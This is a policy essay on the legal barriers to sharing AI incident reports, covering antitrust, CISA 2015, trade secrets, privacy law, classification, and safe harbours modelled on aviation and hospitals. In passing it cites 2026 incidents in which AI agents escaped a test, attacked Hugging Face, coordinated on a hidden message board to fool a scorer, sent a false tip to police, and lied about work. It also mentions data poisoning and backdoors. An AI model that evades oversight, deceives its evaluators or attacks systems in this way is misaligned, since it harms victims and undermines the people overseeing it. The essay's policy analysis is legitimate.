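Most of the known problem with AI incident reporting is that too few reports are made. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare portal incident before it told the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Most of the 84-day delay therefore came before the company noticed the access, but a substantial part came from its decision to finish investigating first. Fischer and Presta also write that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

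A requirement to report within 72 hours might have eliminated most of the month-long delay in the Australian case, if it had covered that type of event and required reporting to the Australian government. It would not have made OpenAI notice the access any earlier. The Philadelphia tip, the visa applications and Anthropic's three intrusions mainly called for better monitoring, because events must be noticed before anyone can report them. Sharing information mattered most in the Hugging Face case, where two companies each held records that explained the other's.

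Authorities have had so little information to share that exchange between them has hardly been tested. California's emergency office must produce annual summaries of reported incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029. If developers file only what the definitions require, the early summaries may be nearly empty.

Sharing reports between government offices will matter more as the number of reports grows. From January, a developer could send much the same account of a single serious event to offices in three states and to the EU. An escape that hurt nobody might be reported only to the three federal agencies, and only if the developer volunteered it. The state offices would then learn of disasters without having seen the earlier warnings that went to the federal agencies.

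## Legal limits on passing AI incident information on

American law seldom forbids an AI developer to tell others about an incident. A contract, a request or the company's own decision can lift most of the limits that companies mention. Antitrust law, which they mention most, deters them largely because it is unclear what it prohibits. The strictest prohibitions apply to government officials, who can go to prison for passing on classified documents. The barrier premise, that law stops the bodies holding the evidence from sharing it, therefore holds in only some channels.

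### Antitrust law between developers

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any competitive benefits. Companies that only exchange technical facts about a safety failure would normally face this more lenient test. If OpenAI told Google that a software flaw had let agents out of a test environment, Google would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's prices or plans. It would learn much more if OpenAI added that it was postponing a model for three months. If the two companies then agreed to postpone their models, a court might see an illegal restriction of output.

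Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists disclosing incidents and near misses among the ways labs could cooperate. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can keep labs from cooperating, even if their fear of one has no good legal basis.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how unclear law can keep a researcher from warning other companies about a risk that probably affects their models too. In-house lawyers are not sure enough of the law to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, so the researcher needs a legal review, and a busy one may not bother to ask for it. Employees of leading developers often give this explanation in off-the-record meetings. The article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject and whose organisation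 advised the sponsors of the current bill, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as a legal one. The article does concede that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify "distillation", in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation but were unsure what they could lawfully share.

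However, distillation is an unusually hard case. Companies that fight it are defending their commercial lead as well as public safety, and the obvious countermeasure is for all of them to refuse the same customers, which looks like a boycott. A warning about an agent that escaped from a test raises neither problem, so Meserole's evidence is weaker support for the claim that antitrust law stops companies from sharing incident reports.

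The government has added to the uncertainty. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They had already withdrawn policy statements on health care that contained safe harbours, or promises not to penalise people who shared information in stated ways, according to DLA Piper (2026). The agencies then asked the public to comment on new guidance by 24 April 2026. They had issued no guidance on AI security when the Just Security article appeared after the Hugging Face breach. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for a warning about a flaw that attackers could use within days.

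Many antitrust specialists doubt that the law itself is the problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects experts' views on how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, though many of them wanted guidance or faster opinions from the agencies. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Agreements to slow down are a harder case than incident reports, so if ordinary antitrust principles can handle the agreements, they should be able to handle the reports. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

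### Whether anyone has been punished for sharing

No American enforcer is known to have acted against AI companies for exchanging safety information. The closest case is *Buist v. Anthropic*, a private suit that four paying users filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The users allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the users do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

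The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not the sharing of warnings, but it may still make lawyers more cautious. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. Plaintiffs may therefore use a company's public request for legal permission as evidence against it.

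Two older antitrust cases show that the main legal danger lies in competitors agreeing to compete less. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement to share pollution-control technology to delay introducing it, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety. Neither case involved punishing a company for telling a rival about a hazard.

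Fear therefore seems to be the main obstacle to sharing incident information. Mistaken beliefs had a similar effect in 2001, but Barbara Grewe could compare the FBI analyst "Jane's" belief with written rules and show that it was wrong. Nobody can yet do that for an exchange between AI labs, because the authorities have not taken a position. A top American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The uncertainty of the companies' lawyers is therefore more defensible than Jane's mistake.

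### The proposed exemption

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or help about certain AI security risks, without requiring them to tell the government. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models, if they first gave the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

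The list of risks fits the incidents of 2026 fairly well. It covers AI that could substantially reduce a developer's, evaluator's or authority's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, including through deceptive or evasive activity. The agents' message board at OpenAI would probably qualify. The bill also covers backdoors and manipulated training data, but only if they create a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms or benefit a hostile state. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not qualify.

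A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did served another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about prices and costs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop even a well-meant arrangement if it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. These safeguards are sensible, but because of them a cautious lawyer would still want to review an exchange beforehand. The bill would also leave privacy law and contracts unchanged, and it would not require anyone to share information.

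The U.S. House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

The main objections are to coordinated slowdowns. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar suspicion that the companies want protection from competitors. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by passing only the part on exchanging information, which is the part that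 matters for incident reports.

### CISA 2015 and its expiry date

Congress has solved a similar problem before. By 2014, lawyers had warned some companies that exchanging information about cyber threats with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was not an obstacle to legitimate sharing of this kind. Their announcement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) 20 months later. According to the Just Security article, the law probably changed little about what companies were allowed to do but made them far more certain of it.

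CISA 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, and it protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). It overrides other laws that might forbid this sharing, including antitrust and privacy laws. The law does not require anyone to share, but a company that does must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

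A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The threat must be an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a model's behaviour can qualify if it amounts to an attack.

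| Information a developer might share | Cyber threat indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and server names from the Hugging Face breach | Yes | They identify an intrusion |
| The software flaw that OpenAI's agents used | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| The agents' apparent wish to fool the test's scorer | Uncertain | It explains an attack but does not describe its method |
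| Malicious text planted in public code to corrupt a model | Uncertain | Nobody broke into a system to plant it |
| A model lying about work it has not done | Probably not | It attacks no system |
| The false tip sent to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | The model used a form open to the public |

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes this case and cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. Developers who train on the same public text have reason to warn one another about such attacks.

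If an attacker breaks into a developer's training data, a description of the attack is plainly a cyber threat indicator under CISA 2015. If someone publishes poisoned text and waits for developers to copy it, a description of that is less clearly one. A developer could argue that the poisoner was making an unauthorised effort to damage the model's integrity. That seems to me a reasonable use of ordinary language, but companies value CISA 2015 because it lets them share information without having to make such arguments.

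CISA 2015 would cover much of what OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other in July, so the claim in the Just Security article that it does not cover the current set of AI risks is too broad. But the law omits the signs that a safety researcher might care about most, such as deception that has not yet harmed any computer system.

On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that CISA 2015 was still due to expire on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described an effort to put a ten-year renewal in the defence bill. Banks and utilities are among the industries that want the law's liability protections to last through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*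 (DiMolfetta, 2026). The obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Sharing would remain legal if the law expired, and past exchanges would keep their protection. New exchanges would return to the legal uncertainty of 2014, and developers would have no specific antitrust protection for them, even when sharing the parts of an AI incident that are ordinary hacking.

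### Trade secrets and the Forum's agreement

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not stop the company from revealing its own secrets, but careless disclosure can end the protection, so a developer will normally want a confidentiality agreement before it shows a rival how its test environment failed. An agreement also has to cover anything the developer learned in confidence from a customer or supplier. Companies can remove this limit by contract, and six have done so.

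The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as data poisoning and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
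- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, using a system designed to comply with antitrust law. Lawyers for six large competitors were willing to approve these exchanges, which is good evidence that antitrust law does not prohibit them. The update is weak evidence of how much the companies share, because it gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute, which compared companies' practices in 2025, also found it unclear how the information-sharing agreement was being used.

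The agreement could have covered OpenAI's message board, because agents organising themselves against the rules is a form of model autonomy. But the agreement is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff had not treated the board as important. Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, is not a member of the Forum, so a warning shared there would not have reached it. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers are also outside the Forum, though the Forum plans to try exchanging information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

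The Frontier Model Forum, which takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, warned at a workshop in May that a badly designed sharing arrangement could accidentally trigger reporting duties. This could happen in New York from January. A developer that receives a rival's warning might check its own logs, find the same problem and then have 72 hours to report it. To avoid this, a company might prefer not to receive the warning.

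### Users' conversations

Developers can tell the government about most events in their own tests without anyone's permission. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies voluntarily briefing agencies on new capabilities and preliminary test results. But privacy law matters when the evidence is a user's messages.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that provide communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with some listed exceptions. Courts have not settled how far the Act covers chatbots, since a user typing to a model is not writing to another person, but a cautious lawyer will assume that it applies. The Act allows providers to give records such as account names to another company but generally not to the government, so a developer may find it easier to use this kind of evidence to warn a competitor than to warn the FBI.

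One exception allows a provider to give the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Another applies if the user consents, which companies often ask users to do in their terms of service. The Act permits disclosure in these cases but does not require it.

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was a credible and imminent plan for serious physical harm, which is close to the wording of the emergency exception. The law may have influenced the company's policy, although OpenAI described the threshold as its own. The exception also refers to American authorities, so a company wanting to warn the Canadian police might have needed to go through the FBI or rely on the user's consent. These complications could delay a warning by hours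 or days, but they do not explain the eight months between the account ban and the attack.

Of the types of barrier found in 2001, the Act is a prohibition, with an exception that depends on a company's judgement. It has little effect on the other incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face breach, the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications all happened in the developers' own tests, so reporting them would not have required disclosing a user's private conversation.

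### Contracts with evaluators

An outside evaluator normally has to promise confidentiality before it can examine an unreleased model or a company's logs, because few developers would give it access otherwise. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

A developer can release an evaluator from a confidentiality contract at any time. But an evaluator who finds that the developer has ignored a dangerous result would have to ask that same developer for permission to tell anyone. Contracts could avoid this by naming an authority that the evaluator may always inform about a serious danger. Developers might resist, but the clause would be a small burden if they intended to report such dangers anyway.

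Government evaluators face a stricter rule, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation. Staff at CAISI, the US government's evaluator, therefore could not simply forward one developer's confidential test results to another. They could ask the first developer for consent, or issue a warning that left the secrets out.

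### Staff secrecy and the dismissals at OpenAI

Developers also restrict what their employees may tell outsiders. Some restriction is necessary because a researcher who knows how to defeat a model's safeguards could do serious damage by talking carelessly, but the same rules can also stop employees from warning outsiders about a danger.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the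 manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not show who is right. That depends on what the researchers told METR, what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and whether the company had tolerated similar conversations before. An employer can have a legitimate complaint about how someone shared information even if sharing it was useful.

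The effect on other employees is the same whatever the answer. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, involved contact with an outside evaluator, and they know of nobody who lost a job for telling an evaluator too little. FBI agents faced the same barrier before 2001, when they could be penalized for sharing information but not for withholding it. OpenAI could reduce this barrier by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and naming someone who can answer questions quickly.

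Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. California's SB 53 covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. These recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about the June message board could not have been sure of meeting this threshold, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone.

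Other laws provide some of the missing protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to the authorities, and federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. All these laws offer more to an employee who suspects that the company has broken a rule than to someone who has seen a worrying near miss that no law requires the company to report.

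### Between governments

California's law allows the emergency office and the Attorney General to pass critical safety incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Other states and foreign regulators are not on the list, so New York might have to obtain a Californian report through a federal agency or ask the developer for its own copy.

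Some state laws set stricter limits on sharing the separate assessments of risk from companies' internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that states would collect this information but be unable to share it, and they give the example of a report that stays within an Illinois agency. Internal models are often more capable than public ones, and the federal government has more of the expertise and authority needed to respond to a national security threat. The premise that a legal barrier prevents sharing is right here, because even an official who reads the law correctly cannot send the information on.

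Legislatures adopted such clauses because companies report more candidly when they expect confidentiality. But a state could keep a report from the public and competitors while letting federal security agencies see it.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is more flexible. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, but it does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings across borders within the EU. Under paragraph 5, the Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to get information this way, because the AI Office may receive reports that no American agency has.

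An arrangement would need an American partner, and it is not obvious which agency that should be. Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", but CAISI evaluates models and does not regulate them. The FTC is a regulator but does not specialise in AI safety. Governments could solve this mainly by negotiating an agreement rather than changing the law. Until they do, officials in Brussels could hold OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach as confidential information, and American officials would have to request it from OpenAI.

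### Classification and clearances

Classification is the strictest limit. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials may give classified information only to people who have a security clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need the information for their work. Officials who break the rules can lose their jobs or go to prison.

Classification rules mostly restrict what the government can tell developers. A company's own account of an incident is not classified, however serious the incident, because the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. But if the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service was trying to poison the training data of an American model, the agency could not describe the evidence to an engineer who lacked a clearance, so the developer might have the poisoned text without recognizing it.

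Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. They ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among measures for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The paper recommends that the government share classified threat intelligence with labs and adapt its staff vetting to AI companies. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from some of the recommendations, but in practice labs would need vetted staff to receive secret intelligence.

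A cleared engineer who reads a secret report cannot explain it to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to fix the model. The agency would often do better to write an unclassified version with the facts a developer needs, like the tear lines on the CIA's threat reports. The order also lets the head of an agency disclose secrets to people without clearance in an emergency, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country.

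Pooling incident reports can produce classified information, because the 2009 order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection and that no single fact reveals. Suppose six developers each report a minor flaw, and an analyst realises that someone could combine the flaws to attack the power grid. The government might reasonably classify that conclusion, and the developers who supplied the facts might then be unable to read it. Officials could also classify such conclusions too readily, just as the NSA was too ready to put the caveats on its counterterrorism reports.

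### Which limits are prohibitions

None of the outright prohibitions clearly explains a delay in the known incidents of 2026. They could matter more in future cases involving foreign intelligence services, dangerous users or reports held by state agencies. In the table, "agreement" means that the people concerned could remove the limit themselves by asking for permission or signing a contract.

| Limit | What it restricts | Way through | Kind |
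|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials telling uncleared people about secret intelligence | A clearance, an unclassified version or emergency approval | Prohibition |
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees revealing companies' secrets | The company's consent or legal authority | Prohibition |
| State rules on internal-use assessments | Some state agencies passing the assessments on | A change in state law | Prohibition |
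| Stored Communications Act | Providers disclosing users' messages | The user's consent or an emergency | Prohibition, though uncertain for chatbots |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | EU authorities sharing confidential reports with other countries | A confidentiality arrangement | Agreement |
| Trade secrets | Developers revealing technical details without losing protection | A confidentiality contract | Agreement |
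| Evaluators' contracts | Evaluators revealing what they found | The developer's consent | Agreement |
| Staff secrecy rules | Employees talking to outsiders | The employer's permission, or whistleblower law in some cases | Agreement, with a penalty for misjudging it |
| Antitrust law on incident facts | Developers warning competitors | Official guidance or an exemption | Mainly uncertainty |
| Antitrust law on joint delays | Developers agreeing to postpone models | An exemption | Uncertainty, with a serious risk of illegality |
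| Limits of CISA 2015 | Protection for sharing evidence of misbehaviour that is not hacking | A broader definition, and renewal of the law | Mainly uncertainty |

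## Whether safety reports should be kept from prosecutors and regulators

People usually conclude from the 9/11 attacks that governments should stop separating those who gather warnings from those who enforce the law. Yet several proposals for AI would create such a separation. Under these, a developer could tell a safety office how its model had escaped from a test, and no regulator or prosecutor could use that account to punish the company. GovAI, for instance, wants governments to try safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.

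### Use restrictions, safe harbours and immunity

Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace and reports the mistake. Under a use restriction, the aviation authority may not use the report against the pilot, but it can still bring a case if radar recorded the flight. Under a safe harbour, the authority promises not to penalise a pilot who meets stated reporting conditions, such as reporting within ten days. It could still record a violation, but it would not suspend the pilot's licence. Under immunity, the authority could not bring a case over the flight, even if radar recorded it.

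People often use "safe harbour" for all of these, so the conditions matter more than the name. Some safe harbours protect only the act of sharing. The antitrust exemption proposed in Congress, for example, would protect a company from antitrust liability for warning a competitor about an escaped agent, but not from a suit over what the agent did.

Confidentiality keeps a report from the public and from competitors, but the official who receives it can still act on it. Illinois, for example, will send developers' reports directly to its Attorney General, whose job includes suing companies. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is also weak protection, because a report can be damaging evidence without being an admission.

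### What a candid report reveals

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company did not take reasonable care, and a statement that its engineers had seen the problem a month earlier would be strong evidence of that.

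A company's lawyers will therefore probably recommend a short report. It might say that an agent reached the internet and that the company has fixed the fault, but leave out two earlier episodes that staff had noticed and dismissed. The American state laws would allow this, since they require only a short and plain statement. Fear of lawsuits may reduce the detail in reports more than the number of reports, and analysts need that detail to work out whether two incidents had the same cause.

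Without any safe harbour, OpenAI published damaging details about the Hugging Face breach, including that its staff had traced the agents' message board on 27 June and let the run continue. But when it published them, Hugging Face had already announced the breach and outside investigators were preparing their own report. A company has much less reason to be so open about a near miss that no one else knows about.

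### The FTC and the state attorneys general

In October 2026 the US government demanded candour from AI companies and began collecting evidence against them in the same week. In a statement on 9 October, the White House task force called immediate disclosure "not optional" and told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

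Five days later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, asking for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Such demands help the government gather evidence before possible litigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

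The subpoenas were not simply a punishment for reporting. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC opened its investigation in the summer, months before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip. The agency is also looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, such as misleading users, which a company can do without having had an incident.

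Still, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders, so a company that reported to the task force would be reporting to the head of an agency that was investigating the industry. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Without a rule, a company would have to rely on officials' promise to keep its report out of an enforcement file, and they do not seem to have made one.

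Earlier writers did not always see this difficulty. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report incidents and near misses to government, and named the FTC among the relevant agencies. They wanted the recipients to have the legal authority to act on the reports. That makes sense if the aim is to address dangers, but the same authority gives companies a reason to report less.

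In *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, Condon (2026) reported in June that several states had also subpoenaed OpenAI over its users' safety. On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. A case like this depends heavily on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew. A frank safety report might be the best evidence of that difference, so OpenAI has a reason to write fewer such reports, and the states have a strong reason to oppose any law that would keep those reports from them.

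No public evidence shows that either company has become less candid since October, although outsiders would have trouble telling if one had.

The task force may have recognised the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. But EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says the 12 November discussion was partly about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. By that account, the encouragement was directed at likely victims, and a developer whose own agent had escaped might get no relief from liability. In either case, advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

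### Aviation's confidential reports

Advocates of protected reporting usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. This is an especially clear case for pooling reports of near misses, because a single report from United might have prevented the crash.

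The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports.

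The system combines a use restriction with a limited safe harbour. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached.

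NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. This is good evidence that people will report their mistakes under these conditions, but weaker evidence that the reports have made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The totals also don't measure how often things go wrong, because people choose what to report.

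The system may succeed partly because pilots' violations are likely to be detected even if they don't report them, which is less true of AI developers' incidents. A pilot who strays into closed airspace has probably appeared on someone's radar, so the waiver is valuable. A developer whose agent briefly leaves a test may have the only record of it. If nobody else is likely to find out, the company can already avoid penalties by staying silent, and a waiver adds little. Safe harbours would therefore work better alongside rules that made discovery more likely, such as requirements to keep logs and let inspectors see them.

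Another difference is that NASA receives reports mainly from individuals, who fear for their own licences, whereas most AI proposals concern reports from companies. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and may worry more that their employer will dismiss or sue them. A close copy of the aviation system would let engineers report near misses without their company's permission, and would protect them from both the company and the government.

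The FAA also has other channels, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. For AI, they suggest that one system might collect developers' accounts of near misses, while another might take complaints from the public and lead to audits by a regulator. A company would then have some protection for what it reported voluntarily, but could not stop an injured person from complaining about the same event.

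### Weaker results in medicine

American hospitals have had protected reporting for two decades, with weaker results. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts of errors to a "patient safety organization" for analysis. Lawyers generally cannot obtain those accounts for a lawsuit, though they can still obtain the patient's medical record. The health department's inspector general reported that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations by 2019, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But the national database meant to combine the reports did not open until that year.

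Many errors were never reported. In 2012 the same inspector general estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Often the staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Legal protection can do little about this, and the AI incidents of 2026 suggest a similar limit. Anthropic said nothing about the Philadelphia tip for ten weeks because it had not noticed the tip, not because it feared a lawsuit.

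Hospitals also had difficulty with the limits of the protection. The supreme courts of Kentucky in 2014 and Florida in 2017 ruled that it did not cover certain incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep or produce. AI developers could face the same difficulty, because one event might require a report to California and also be the subject of a voluntary, protected report to a federal agency, with nearly the same text in both. Unless the law specifies in advance which report a court can see, a cautious company will write both as if a plaintiff will read them.

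### What victims and regulators could lose

A person injured by an AI agent starts with very little evidence, because the developer has the logs. If the law also lets the developer withhold its own explanation, the person may not even learn which fault to ask about. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules. That preference makes the loss of evidence more serious. Experts already doubt that American law covers agents that act on their own. Broad protection for reports would take evidence away from the plaintiffs the administration relies on to keep companies careful.

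Hoefer notes that a body of incident reports could also help judges distinguish failures that a company should have foreseen from failures that were new. If ten developers had already reported the same kind of escape, an eleventh would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Published summaries without company names would be enough for this purpose, so it supports publishing patterns of failure more than letting plaintiffs see every report.

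A company can also use a report to escape the consequences of something it did knowingly. Besides NASA's system, aviation has an FAA programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations, provided they stop the violation at once and fix its cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had made almost 60,000 flights with 46 aircraft that had not had required inspections for fuselage cracks. It kept flying some of them for several more days, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. This became public because two FAA inspectors complained and Congress held a hearing in 2008. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

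The programme's rules were sound, since an airline that was still breaking the law did not qualify. They failed because the official applying them was too close to the airline. An AI safety office that relied on a handful of developers for information would face similar pressure to please them, so someone outside the office should be able to check whether a company has met the conditions.

### How the wall was meant to work

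The wall also had a defensible purpose, to stop prosecutors from using intelligence wiretaps as an easy way to build ordinary criminal cases. Under the July 1995 procedures, prosecutors could not direct the surveillance, but they could receive evidence of serious crimes from it and seek to use that evidence in court.

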